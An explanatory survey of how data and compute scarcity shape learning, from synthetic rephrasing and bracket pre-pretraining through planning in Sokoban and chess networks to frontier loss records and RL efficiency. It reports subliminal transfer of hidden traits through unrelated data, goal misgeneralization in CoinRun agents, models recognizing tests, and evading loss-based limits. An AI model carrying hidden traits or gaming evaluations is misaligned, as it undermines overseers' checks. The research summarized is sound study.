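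Kim and colleagues offer some evidence that the student is not only catching up with the generator. If it were, a stronger student should gain less, but a student five times as large gained more. They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B improved on a factual task by training on its own rephrasings. Neither result shows how much a frontier model would gain from rephrasing its entire pretraining corpus.

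### Training on brackets before text

Some synthetic data contain no facts about the world. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models on artificial sequences for 500 steps before the usual training on ordinary text. In the main task, the sequences consisted of several types of bracket, interleaved so that a closing bracket could come long after its opening bracket.

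For models with 3 billion parameters, this short bracket warm-up raised average benchmark scores by 1.3 points after 21 billion tokens of text. A warm-up on sequences from cellular automata raised them by 1.2 points, and one on additional ordinary text by only about 0.2. In a longer run, a model with the bracket warm-up scored higher after 63 billion tokens than one without it did after 84 billion. A model with 7 billion parameters gained 0.6 points on average.

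Yamaguchi and colleagues found that models trained to match brackets became better at repeating a list of words from earlier in the text. Their grammar did not consistently improve, although earlier researchers thought that matching brackets prepared a model for grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the useful tasks teach a model to find a specific earlier position, which is also what an induction head does, but they did not look for induction heads inside the models.

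This is the clearest case of a new task helping, because the brackets add no knowledge and the control with extra text rules out longer training as the cause. But the benefit depends heavily on the task. A warm-up on removing duplicate symbols from a list lowered scores by 7.2 points. The researchers suspect this task taught models to keep a running record of symbols without locating any of them.

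### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Synthetic data can also pass a teacher model's traits to a student model even when the data never mention them, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 as *subliminal learning*. They instructed a teacher to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts. A student fine-tuned only on those numbers sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B.

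The condition is that the teacher and the student share an initialization, which for language models means starting from the same base model. A short calculation shows why this matters when training has given the teacher its trait. Let both models start with weights θ₀, and let training change the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small gradient step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

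Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So the student usually moves towards the teacher's change, and never away from it, whatever inputs it trains on. If the student's starting weights differ from the teacher's, it has a different J and the argument fails. The calculation also does not directly cover the cat experiment, because the teacher's trait there came from an instruction rather than a change in its weights.

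The number sequences added many examples of one trivial task, yet they changed how the student behaved on other tasks. Filtering out mentions of cats would not have prevented this, because the data contained none. This mechanism is unlikely to explain the gains from rephrasing, because the students in those studies started from random weights and learned from text generated by unrelated models.

Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. The study focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is harder to tell whether this explanation holds for the GPT models.

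## Game-playing agents: learned search and learned goals

Researchers who train networks on computer games can control how scarce the data is. Many of these networks learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program called an *agent* tries actions and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Developers also use this method on language models. Games are also a good place to look for learned search, because playing well often depends on comparing possible futures.

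### Learning to plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small maze onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Programs for such games usually plan with a model of the game, which lets them try out moves before making one. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) tested whether agents would learn to plan when given neither a model nor a search procedure.

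The network has a memory laid out like the board, and it updates the numbers for each square using those for nearby squares. The large version has three layers and runs them three times before every move, while the small version has one layer and runs it once. The large version has about 17 percent more parameters (2.04 million instead of 1.75 million) but does roughly three times as much computation, so the two differ mainly in the number of computation steps per input. After a billion steps of play, the large version solved 99 percent of new levels. A deep network without a memory solved 96 percent, although it had about 26 times as many parameters.

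The researchers then trained both versions on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels, repeating levels many times when there were few. With 10,000 levels, the large version's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels, while the small version's was 33.5 points lower. More computation per move therefore made the agent less likely to overfit when levels were scarce. When the networks learned by copying an expert's moves, both versions fitted the small training sets about equally well, but the large one again did better on new levels.

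Agents trained on only 1,000 levels also solved fewer of their own training levels, whereas networks in the arithmetic experiments easily memorized small training sets. This is because a reinforcement learner has to find a solution before it can memorize it. Guez and colleagues think a large set of levels helps because an agent can learn from the easier ones before it can solve the harder ones.

Running the layers several times was not essential. A version with nine layers that ran once learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good as the version with three layers that ran three times. It eventually solved 94 percent of harder levels, compared with 91.5 percent for the three-layer version. A single layer that ran nine times was less effective, perhaps because it had no more parameters than the small version.

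Two other tests suggested that the agents were planning. All the training levels had four boxes. On levels with seven, the large version's performance fell by only 3.5 percent, while the small version's fell by 18.5 percent. The researchers also made agents wait for up to ten steps before their first move, which gave the network more computation on the same input. Waiting improved performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 percent, without any new data or training. An ordinary recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, did not benefit from waiting.

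The learned method was faster than conventional search but solved fewer of the hardest levels. The nine-layer network solved 80 percent of them in under 48 minutes of testing, while a tree search guided by a small network solved 94 percent in 10 hours.

But a network that gradually combined many heuristics might also generalize well and improve with extra time, so researchers had to look for plans inside the networks.

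### How the agent stores and extends a plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used *probes*, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to identify moves the agent would make later. Changing these internal plans changed what the agent did. The plans appeared during training alongside the ability to benefit from extra thinking time. The researchers suggested that the agent was searching forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

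Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They studied a network with the same design as the large version and found they could read its plans without a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 *channels*, each with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. For example, one channel might mark the squares from which a box will go right, and another the squares from which it will go down.

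The network builds a plan as follows:

1. It marks possible first moves next to each box and possible last moves next to each target.
2. It extends these path segments a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Straight extensions are stronger than turns, so paths tend to turn only when they can't continue straight.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, allowing a different path to replace it.
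4. If two paths require different moves from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

To test the last step, the researchers built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. At first, both paths appeared with similar strengths. Within two steps, the slightly stronger one eliminated the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both paths remained active.

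Other interventions confirmed that the agent used these channels. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the agent's success rate by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for a random 37 of the path channels. By editing the channels for box movements, the researchers could make the agent take a different move of their choice in 86 percent of cases. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4.

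Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed only one trained network in detail, but they found its main mechanisms in four others. They conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer. It generates several candidate paths and chooses between them, which is much more direct evidence of search than the training requirements in the experiment with hidden automaton cells.

It is less clear that the agent has an internal objective. The researchers argue that the numbers in the path channels work like estimates of value, since targets create positive numbers and obstacles negative ones. But training penalized every extra step, and these numbers don't measure path length. The agent usually prefers the shorter path only because that path connects a box to a target first. Part of its objective is therefore a side effect of the mechanism and is not represented anywhere. The researchers consider this difference from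 the training reward harmless in this case.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with tree search. The network suggests promising moves and the search explores their consequences. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains, the network then learns to predict how often the search visited each move. Training therefore rewards the network for reproducing, in a single pass, the result of a much longer computation.

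*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela's network without the tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it represents each of the board's 64 squares separately. Without the search, it reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

To find positions where look-ahead was most likely to matter, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a smaller version did not. In one of these puzzles, White gives up a knight, a black pawn takes it, and White checkmates with a rook. A player relying on simple heuristics would reject the knight move because it loses a piece. To see why it works, the player has to consider the rook move, which is the third move counting both sides.

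The researchers' main test was *activation patching*. They changed one detail of a position so that the winning move no longer worked, ran the network on the altered position, and copied its internal activity for a single square into a run on the original position. If the copied activity made the network less likely to choose the winning move, that square held information the network needed.

Patching the square where the third move would end had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, it reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 percent. The researchers compared this with the effect of patching other squares, excluding the square where the first move ended and the square they had altered. The largest effect among the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

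They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Blocking that connection alone reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, a larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe could predict the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for predicting its square from an untrained network.

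Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela represents one line of play, not whether it compares several, so they do not claim to have shown search. They also chose difficult positions that Leela had solved, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary games. They note that chess may favor look-ahead unusually strongly. Language models seem to vary in whether they look ahead. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* that Gemma-2-2B improvised a rhyme in a task where Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned one.

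*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) addressed the first limit with 609 puzzles in which Leela's network was roughly evenly split between two good first moves. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if it were weighing the two lines against each other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though probes predicted the seventh only slightly better from Leela's network than from an untrained one.

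The mechanism depended on the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the sequence ended in checkmate, and another head was more active in other positions. Cruz concludes that the experiments aren't enough to tell whether Leela is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching. A network could learn thousands of patterns that each cover several moves, and disrupting a square in one of those patterns would also change the move the network chooses.

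In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) break down the computations of Leela's attention and other layers into simpler parts and report that the network reasons about moves in parallel. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* argues that preferences learned in training can override Leela's look-ahead. If so, a network can contain a look-ahead mechanism without always using its result to choose a move.

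### Playing chess without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, asked how well a network could imitate the results of search given enough data. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had the chess program Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They then trained transformers to predict these estimates. A program plays by scoring each legal move with the network and picks the move with the highest score.

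| Player | Layers | Width | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 8 | 256 | 88.9% | 2025 |
| 136 million parameters | 8 | 1,024 | 94.5% | 2259 |
| 270 million parameters | 16 | 1,024 | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | – | – | 99.8% | 2711 |

The largest network also reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Memorization can't explain its puzzle results, because only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

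Most of the improvement in the table came from making the network wider, while doubling the number of layers added only 40 rating points. In a separate test with a fixed number of parameters, networks with 2 and 4 layers solved 55 and 41 percent of puzzles, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 80, 81 and 80 percent. A shortage of steps per input therefore hurt the shallowest networks badly, but adding steps beyond about eight layers made little difference.

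To study data scarcity, the researchers trained chess networks of several sizes on 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million games. With 10,000 games, networks with 7 million parameters or more began to overfit. With 100,000 games they no longer did, and accuracy rose with the number of games at every network size. In Sokoban, the larger network overfitted less than the smaller one. This may be because the larger Sokoban network gained mostly computation, while a larger chess network also has many more parameters to store positions.

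Variety in the training data probably mattered as well as quantity. The researchers normally removed duplicate positions, which are common in chess because so many games start the same way. When they instead sampled positions as often as they occurred in real games, the share of puzzles solved fell from 83 to 50 percent, which they suspect was due to the loss of variety.

Computation could also make up for a shortage of games. A network trained on Stockfish's estimates for every legal move was 235 rating points stronger than one trained on a single estimate for each position from the same million games. The advantage disappeared when both networks were trained on the same number of estimates. Running Stockfish on every move in effect turned extra computation into extra training data, much as rephrasing documents with a language model does.

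These results don't show whether the networks look ahead. Jenner and colleagues note that the largest one is similar to Leela's network in design and strength, so it may have learned something similar. In winning positions, it sometimes switched between ways to force checkmate without completing any, which suggests that it lacked a lasting plan. But this may be because every forced checkmate had the same score in the training data and the network had no memory of its earlier moves.

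### Scarcity and mechanism in separate studies

The studies that varied data and compute are mostly not the ones that looked for search.

| Study | Amount of data varied? | Compute varied? | Examined the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues | 1,000 to 900,000 levels | Steps per move, network size | No |
| Ruoss and colleagues | 10,000 to 1 million games | Network size, depth | No |
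| Bush and colleagues | No | Stage of training, thinking time | Yes |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Jenner and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Cruz | No | No | Yes |

These studies show that networks can learn to plan or look ahead, but not which kind of scarcity makes this more likely. The best available clue is the small gap between training and test performance when the large Sokoban network was trained on only 10,000 levels. A planning procedure works on any level, so a network that has learned one should need fewer levels than a network that relies on heuristics for particular layouts. But none of these studies compared the plans of agents trained on 1,000 levels with those of agents trained on 900,000. The Sokoban agents would suit such a test because researchers now know where these agents store their plans.

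### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn the wrong goal. In *goal misgeneralization*, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one intended. The standard example uses CoinRun, a simple game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

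Cobbe and colleagues designed the game to measure how well agents generalize. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers can control how many levels an agent trains on. With enough levels and training time, their algorithms learned to play all levels almost optimally, including new ones. Agents trained by reinforcement learning tend to memorize sequences of actions when their training has too little variety.

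In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 game levels, each with a coin at the right-hand end. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This failure required both varied obstacles and a fixed coin position. The varied obstacles taught the agents skills that worked on new levels. Because the coin's position was fixed, "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward in every training level. Another 100,000 levels of the same kind would not have distinguished between the two goals.

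Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, placing the coin randomly in a different share of the levels for each. When the share was only 2 percent, or about 2,000 levels in 100,000, the agents missed the coin much less often than agents trained without any such levels, and larger shares reduced the failures further. Networks in the in-context learning experiments also needed enough variety before they learned the general solution, but the whole task had to vary for them, not just one feature such as the coin's position.

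Counting how often an agent gets the coin can be misleading, because the coin is often on the way to the end of the level. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right and found that it still got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels where the coin was placed randomly. That was only slightly above the study's baseline, and the difference might reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues accounted for this problem by estimating how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Even their agents trained without random placement missed the coin less often than this estimate implied, so these agents may not have been completely indifferent to it.

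In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level during training, which was enough for the agent to find coins throughout the level. Mazes required more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese in the top right corner, then repeated the training with the cheese placed randomly within larger and larger regions around that corner. As the region grew, the agent steadily improved on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

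### Which goal wins when several fit

When the training data fit several goals, the one a network learns depends on which is easiest to learn. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow color more than shape, although the training data favored neither.

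Agents can learn a substitute goal even when it fits the training data imperfectly. In one game, agents earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, agents went out of their way to collect keys they could not use.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favor substitute goals that are simpler than the real one or provide more frequent feedback. Compute scarcity might strengthen this tendency. They cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computation often earned more of the true reward when trained on a substitute. Their own experiments did not vary the amount of computation, so they did not test whether compute scarcity has this effect.

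These agents do not need to search in order to pursue the wrong goal. "Keep moving right and avoid obstacles" could be a set of heuristics with no internal objective. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and they define goal misgeneralization by behavior. Given an agent's path τ through the game, they compare two probabilities:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible goals R

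p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over fixed rules d that turn each observation into an action

where η is the prior probability of each goal or rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward is low but p_agent is higher than p_device. In a simple grid world, a path that led efficiently to the wrong place was about 8 million times more probable under the first formula. A path that mostly wandered at random was about 20 times more probable under the second.

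Another test suggests that an agent may not have a single goal. The CoinRun agents had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimate was highest when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept going right in all 114 trials. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so the researchers could not have predicted the agent's behavior from its reward estimate.

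A developer with few levels that distinguish the real goal from a substitute can train the agent on those levels more often. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the training program searches for levels with high *regret*, where the agent scores far below the best possible score. An agent that always goes to the corner of a maze has high regret only when the cheese is somewhere else, so the program selects more of those levels. This reduced goal misgeneralization in some cases. The method can't help if the cheese is in the corner of every maze the program can generate, because an agent that always goes there has no regret.

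## Loss records and reinforcement learning at frontier laboratories

A program can generate as many new mazes as a developer needs. The companies that build the most capable language models can also generate practice tasks, but they first pretrain their models on a vast body of text, and they rarely reveal how pretraining is going. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a record of pretraining loss, which gives some evidence about whether text or compute is limiting their models.

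### How long the text lasts

Kim and colleagues cited estimates that web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while pretraining compute grows about fourfold. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed, quadrupling compute doubles both, so the demand for text doubles each year. A developer with ten times as much text as its current training run needs would run out in about three and a half years, and one with a hundred times as much would run out in about seven. A tenfold error in estimating the supply therefore changes the date when text runs out by only about three and a half years.

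Training smaller models for longer uses up text sooner. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say frontier models are trained up to 100 times past the Chinchilla ratio. If that means 2,000 tokens per parameter instead of 20, training with the same compute uses ten times as many tokens.

Recent training runs may also be smaller than outsiders assumed. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. If all of that went into pretraining, the formula C = 6ND gives the following upper limits:

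| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 910 billion | 18 trillion |
| 2,000 | 91 billion | 183 trillion |

Llama 3 70B reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, so a developer could probably find enough text for the first run but might run short on the second. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks compute may still be the most important resource in AI development, according to a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). That suggests compute is scarce, but Kaplan was speaking of AI development as a whole, which also needs compute for experiments and reinforcement learning.

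### OpenAI's loss record

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes that most advances in AI come from training models to predict text better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he published the losses of OpenAI's models in the hope that developers would use them as a shared safety measure, although this also showed competitors where OpenAI stood.

The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested all of them on the same held-out sample of its own code and reports *log-perplexity*, another name for the loss per token. A model with a loss of 0.90 gives the actual next token a geometric average probability of about 41 percent, which rises to about 50 percent at a loss of 0.70.

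Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the record for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), puts the speed-up between fourfold and tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend.

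Part of the contrast comes from how little the loss had improved before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

### Why the loss fell faster

Under the Chinchilla formula, each doubling of compute reduces the loss by less than the previous doubling did. As compute grew steadily, the loss should therefore have fallen more and more slowly.

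One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With its pretraining problems solved, OpenAI could have used spare compute for a series of larger runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the leading explanation.

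If gw is right, the average over the whole record is a better guide to the underlying pace than the recent slope. Three and a quarter years at 0.022 a year and half a year at 0.156 average about 0.04 a year, less than double the earlier rate. The fall should also slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog of research and the spare compute.

It should continue if AI systems are making pretraining research itself faster. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027. That forecast doesn't explain what happened in 2026. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know how much compute and text each model used, and which methods were new.

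Part of the change could also be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern, and that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The newer method has a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. Without a correction, the switch would have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the earlier trend look too flat, but it would not have created a fall in 2026.

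Another objection is that a test made of code would favor newer models because they train on more code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous documents. Losses on the three were strongly correlated, which suggests that testing on code rather than other text matters little, at least for those models.

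Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. According to Techkoll, METR suggests that the speedup is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This difference fits gw's account, since a backlog at OpenAI would not have affected Anthropic.

Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that the companies tested on different data and that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 130, but one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.65.

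### Better text instead of more text

Developers who can't get more text can still choose their text more carefully. Patel and Han estimated how much this helped between 2019 and 2025. For each year, they took a public collection of text and a published recipe for building and training a model, then trained small models on combinations of text and recipe. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses are hard to compare between models trained on different text.

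At 10^19 operations of training compute, the improvements in data were equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0, and the improvements in models to multiplying it by 3.7. Adding the two separate effects explained 88 percent of the variation in scores, so they hardly interacted, and the newer text helped old and new models about equally.

These gains come from the quality of the data rather than its quantity. At the Chinchilla ratio, 10^19 operations can train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. The 2019 collection already had about 9 billion tokens, so a model of that size would not have run out of data.

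The gains may be smaller at the frontier. A small model has little capacity to spare for worthless text, while a large one may be able to absorb a lot of it and still learn what is useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a large model trained on it for dozens of epochs may do worse than one trained on a larger, lower-quality collection. Patel and Han add that new model designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment with small models cannot measure.

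If better text has driven much of the progress, a fixed supply could eventually stall it, because developers can filter the same text only so far. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text solves this problem. They also relay researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could speed up the work by trying many ways of selecting text and training a model on each. Developers would then use compute to make up for a shortage of good data.

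### One verdict per attempt

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code that has to pass tests. A model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single pass-or-fail result. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, 2025) calculates how little information that result provides.

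If the model succeeds with probability p, the verdict carries an average of

p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits

In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail result provides at most 1 bit of information on average, when the model passes half the time. This falls to 0.47 bits when the model passes 90 percent of the time and 0.08 bits at 99 percent, because a pass is then expected. In pretraining, by contrast, the model learns from every token. Ord estimates that a token provides at most about 16 bits at the start and around 3 for most of the run.

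For reinforcement learning, Ord considers attempts of 10,000 tokens, which is typical of early reasoning models on competition mathematics, and of a million tokens, which is Ord's guess for software tasks that take a person an hour and a half. The table compares what a model could learn from 10 billion tokens of each kind.

| Training | Information per token | Information from 10 billion tokens |
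|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, after the early stage | About 3 bits | 3.75 gigabytes |
| Attempts of 10,000 tokens | At most 0.0001 bits | 125 kilobytes |
| Attempts of 1 million tokens | At most 0.000001 bits | 1.25 kilobytes |

Suppose a general rule takes 2,000 bits to describe, as in the earlier example of modular addition. A model would need at least 2,000 attempts to pick out that rule from pass-or-fail verdicts alone, or 20 million tokens at 10,000 tokens per attempt. If it already passed 99 percent of the time, it would need about 25,000 attempts.

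Ord supports the estimate of 3 bits per token with a rough calculation for GPT-4, which allows about 30 bits of storage per parameter. Morris and colleagues measured about 3.6 bits per parameter in much smaller models. At that rate, GPT-4 could have stored about 0.36 bits per training token. Pretraining would still provide 3,600 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning with attempts of 10,000 tokens, and 360,000 times as much as with attempts of a million tokens.

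These figures are upper limits, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Partial credit can provide more than one bit per attempt. Some bits are also more useful than others, since a verdict is always about the task, while much of the information in pretraining text is trivial, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning has worked so well because it teaches a narrow range of tasks in depth. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord expects language models trained mostly by reinforcement learning to improve on the tasks developers choose, with fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. Another possible explanation is that a pretrained model already has most of the skills it needs, and learning when to use a rule takes far fewer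 bits than learning the rule. This explanation would fit the suggestion from Kopiczko and colleagues that fine-tuning mostly draws out existing skills.

The same formula applies when a developer reuses a small set of problems. One attempt at each of 1,000 problems provides up to 1,000 bits if the model solves each of them half the time. Once it solves them 99 percent of the time, another round uses as much compute but provides at most 81 bits. Further training then helps little without harder problems. The Sokoban agents that Guez and colleagues trained on only 1,000 levels may have reached this point. Problems can also be too hard, since a model that always fails gets no information.

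Both kinds of scarcity affect reinforcement learning. A shortage of suitable problems makes the verdicts on a model's attempts less informative, and a shortage of compute limits how many verdicts a developer can collect.

### Equal loss, different capability

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's abilities a great deal without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Faisal reports the figures:

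| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three losses lie between 0.902 and 0.904. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss sets a minimum for a model's capability but no maximum.

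Training does not explain the whole difference between GPT-4o and o3. Models like o1 and o3 write out long reasoning before they answer, so they also use more computation on each question. Ranking models at equal numbers of output tokens would help separate the effect of this computation from that of training, but the index lets models use as many tokens as they need.

The two measures also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off. OpenAI's loss was almost flat then. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR showed a matching change. In a preliminary note summarized by Techkoll, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use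 extra output tokens. Improving at this could raise scores while the loss stays the same.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), looks at the companies separately. On this reading, OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement increased once, perhaps when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. The data are sparse, though, and others attribute Anthropic's change to AI coding agents helping with the research.

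Ivanov estimated the progress that pretraining loss does not capture. Among 19 open models released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 percent of that improvement was independent of the loss, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

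A loss or capability score does not show which algorithms a model uses. A lower loss on OpenAI's code could come from remembering more programming idioms, from better heuristics, or from a general procedure for tracking what a program does. Holding the test files out of training prevents a model from reciting them, but a company's code tends to be repetitive, so memorized fragments could still help. Likewise, o3 may have learned new methods through reinforcement learning, or it may apply GPT-4o's methods for more steps.

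### Putting a limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki predicts that models with a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 will have further transformative abilities that perhaps nobody is testing for yet. Pachocki also expects models at that level to recognize more often when they are being tested or trained.

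Kaplan supports sharing the data but objects to a limit based on loss alone. Such a limit would ignore reinforcement learning, so it could have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Companies could also easily evade it by inflating a model's loss so that the model looks less capable than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in training.

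The third objection is that a limit would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behavior. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

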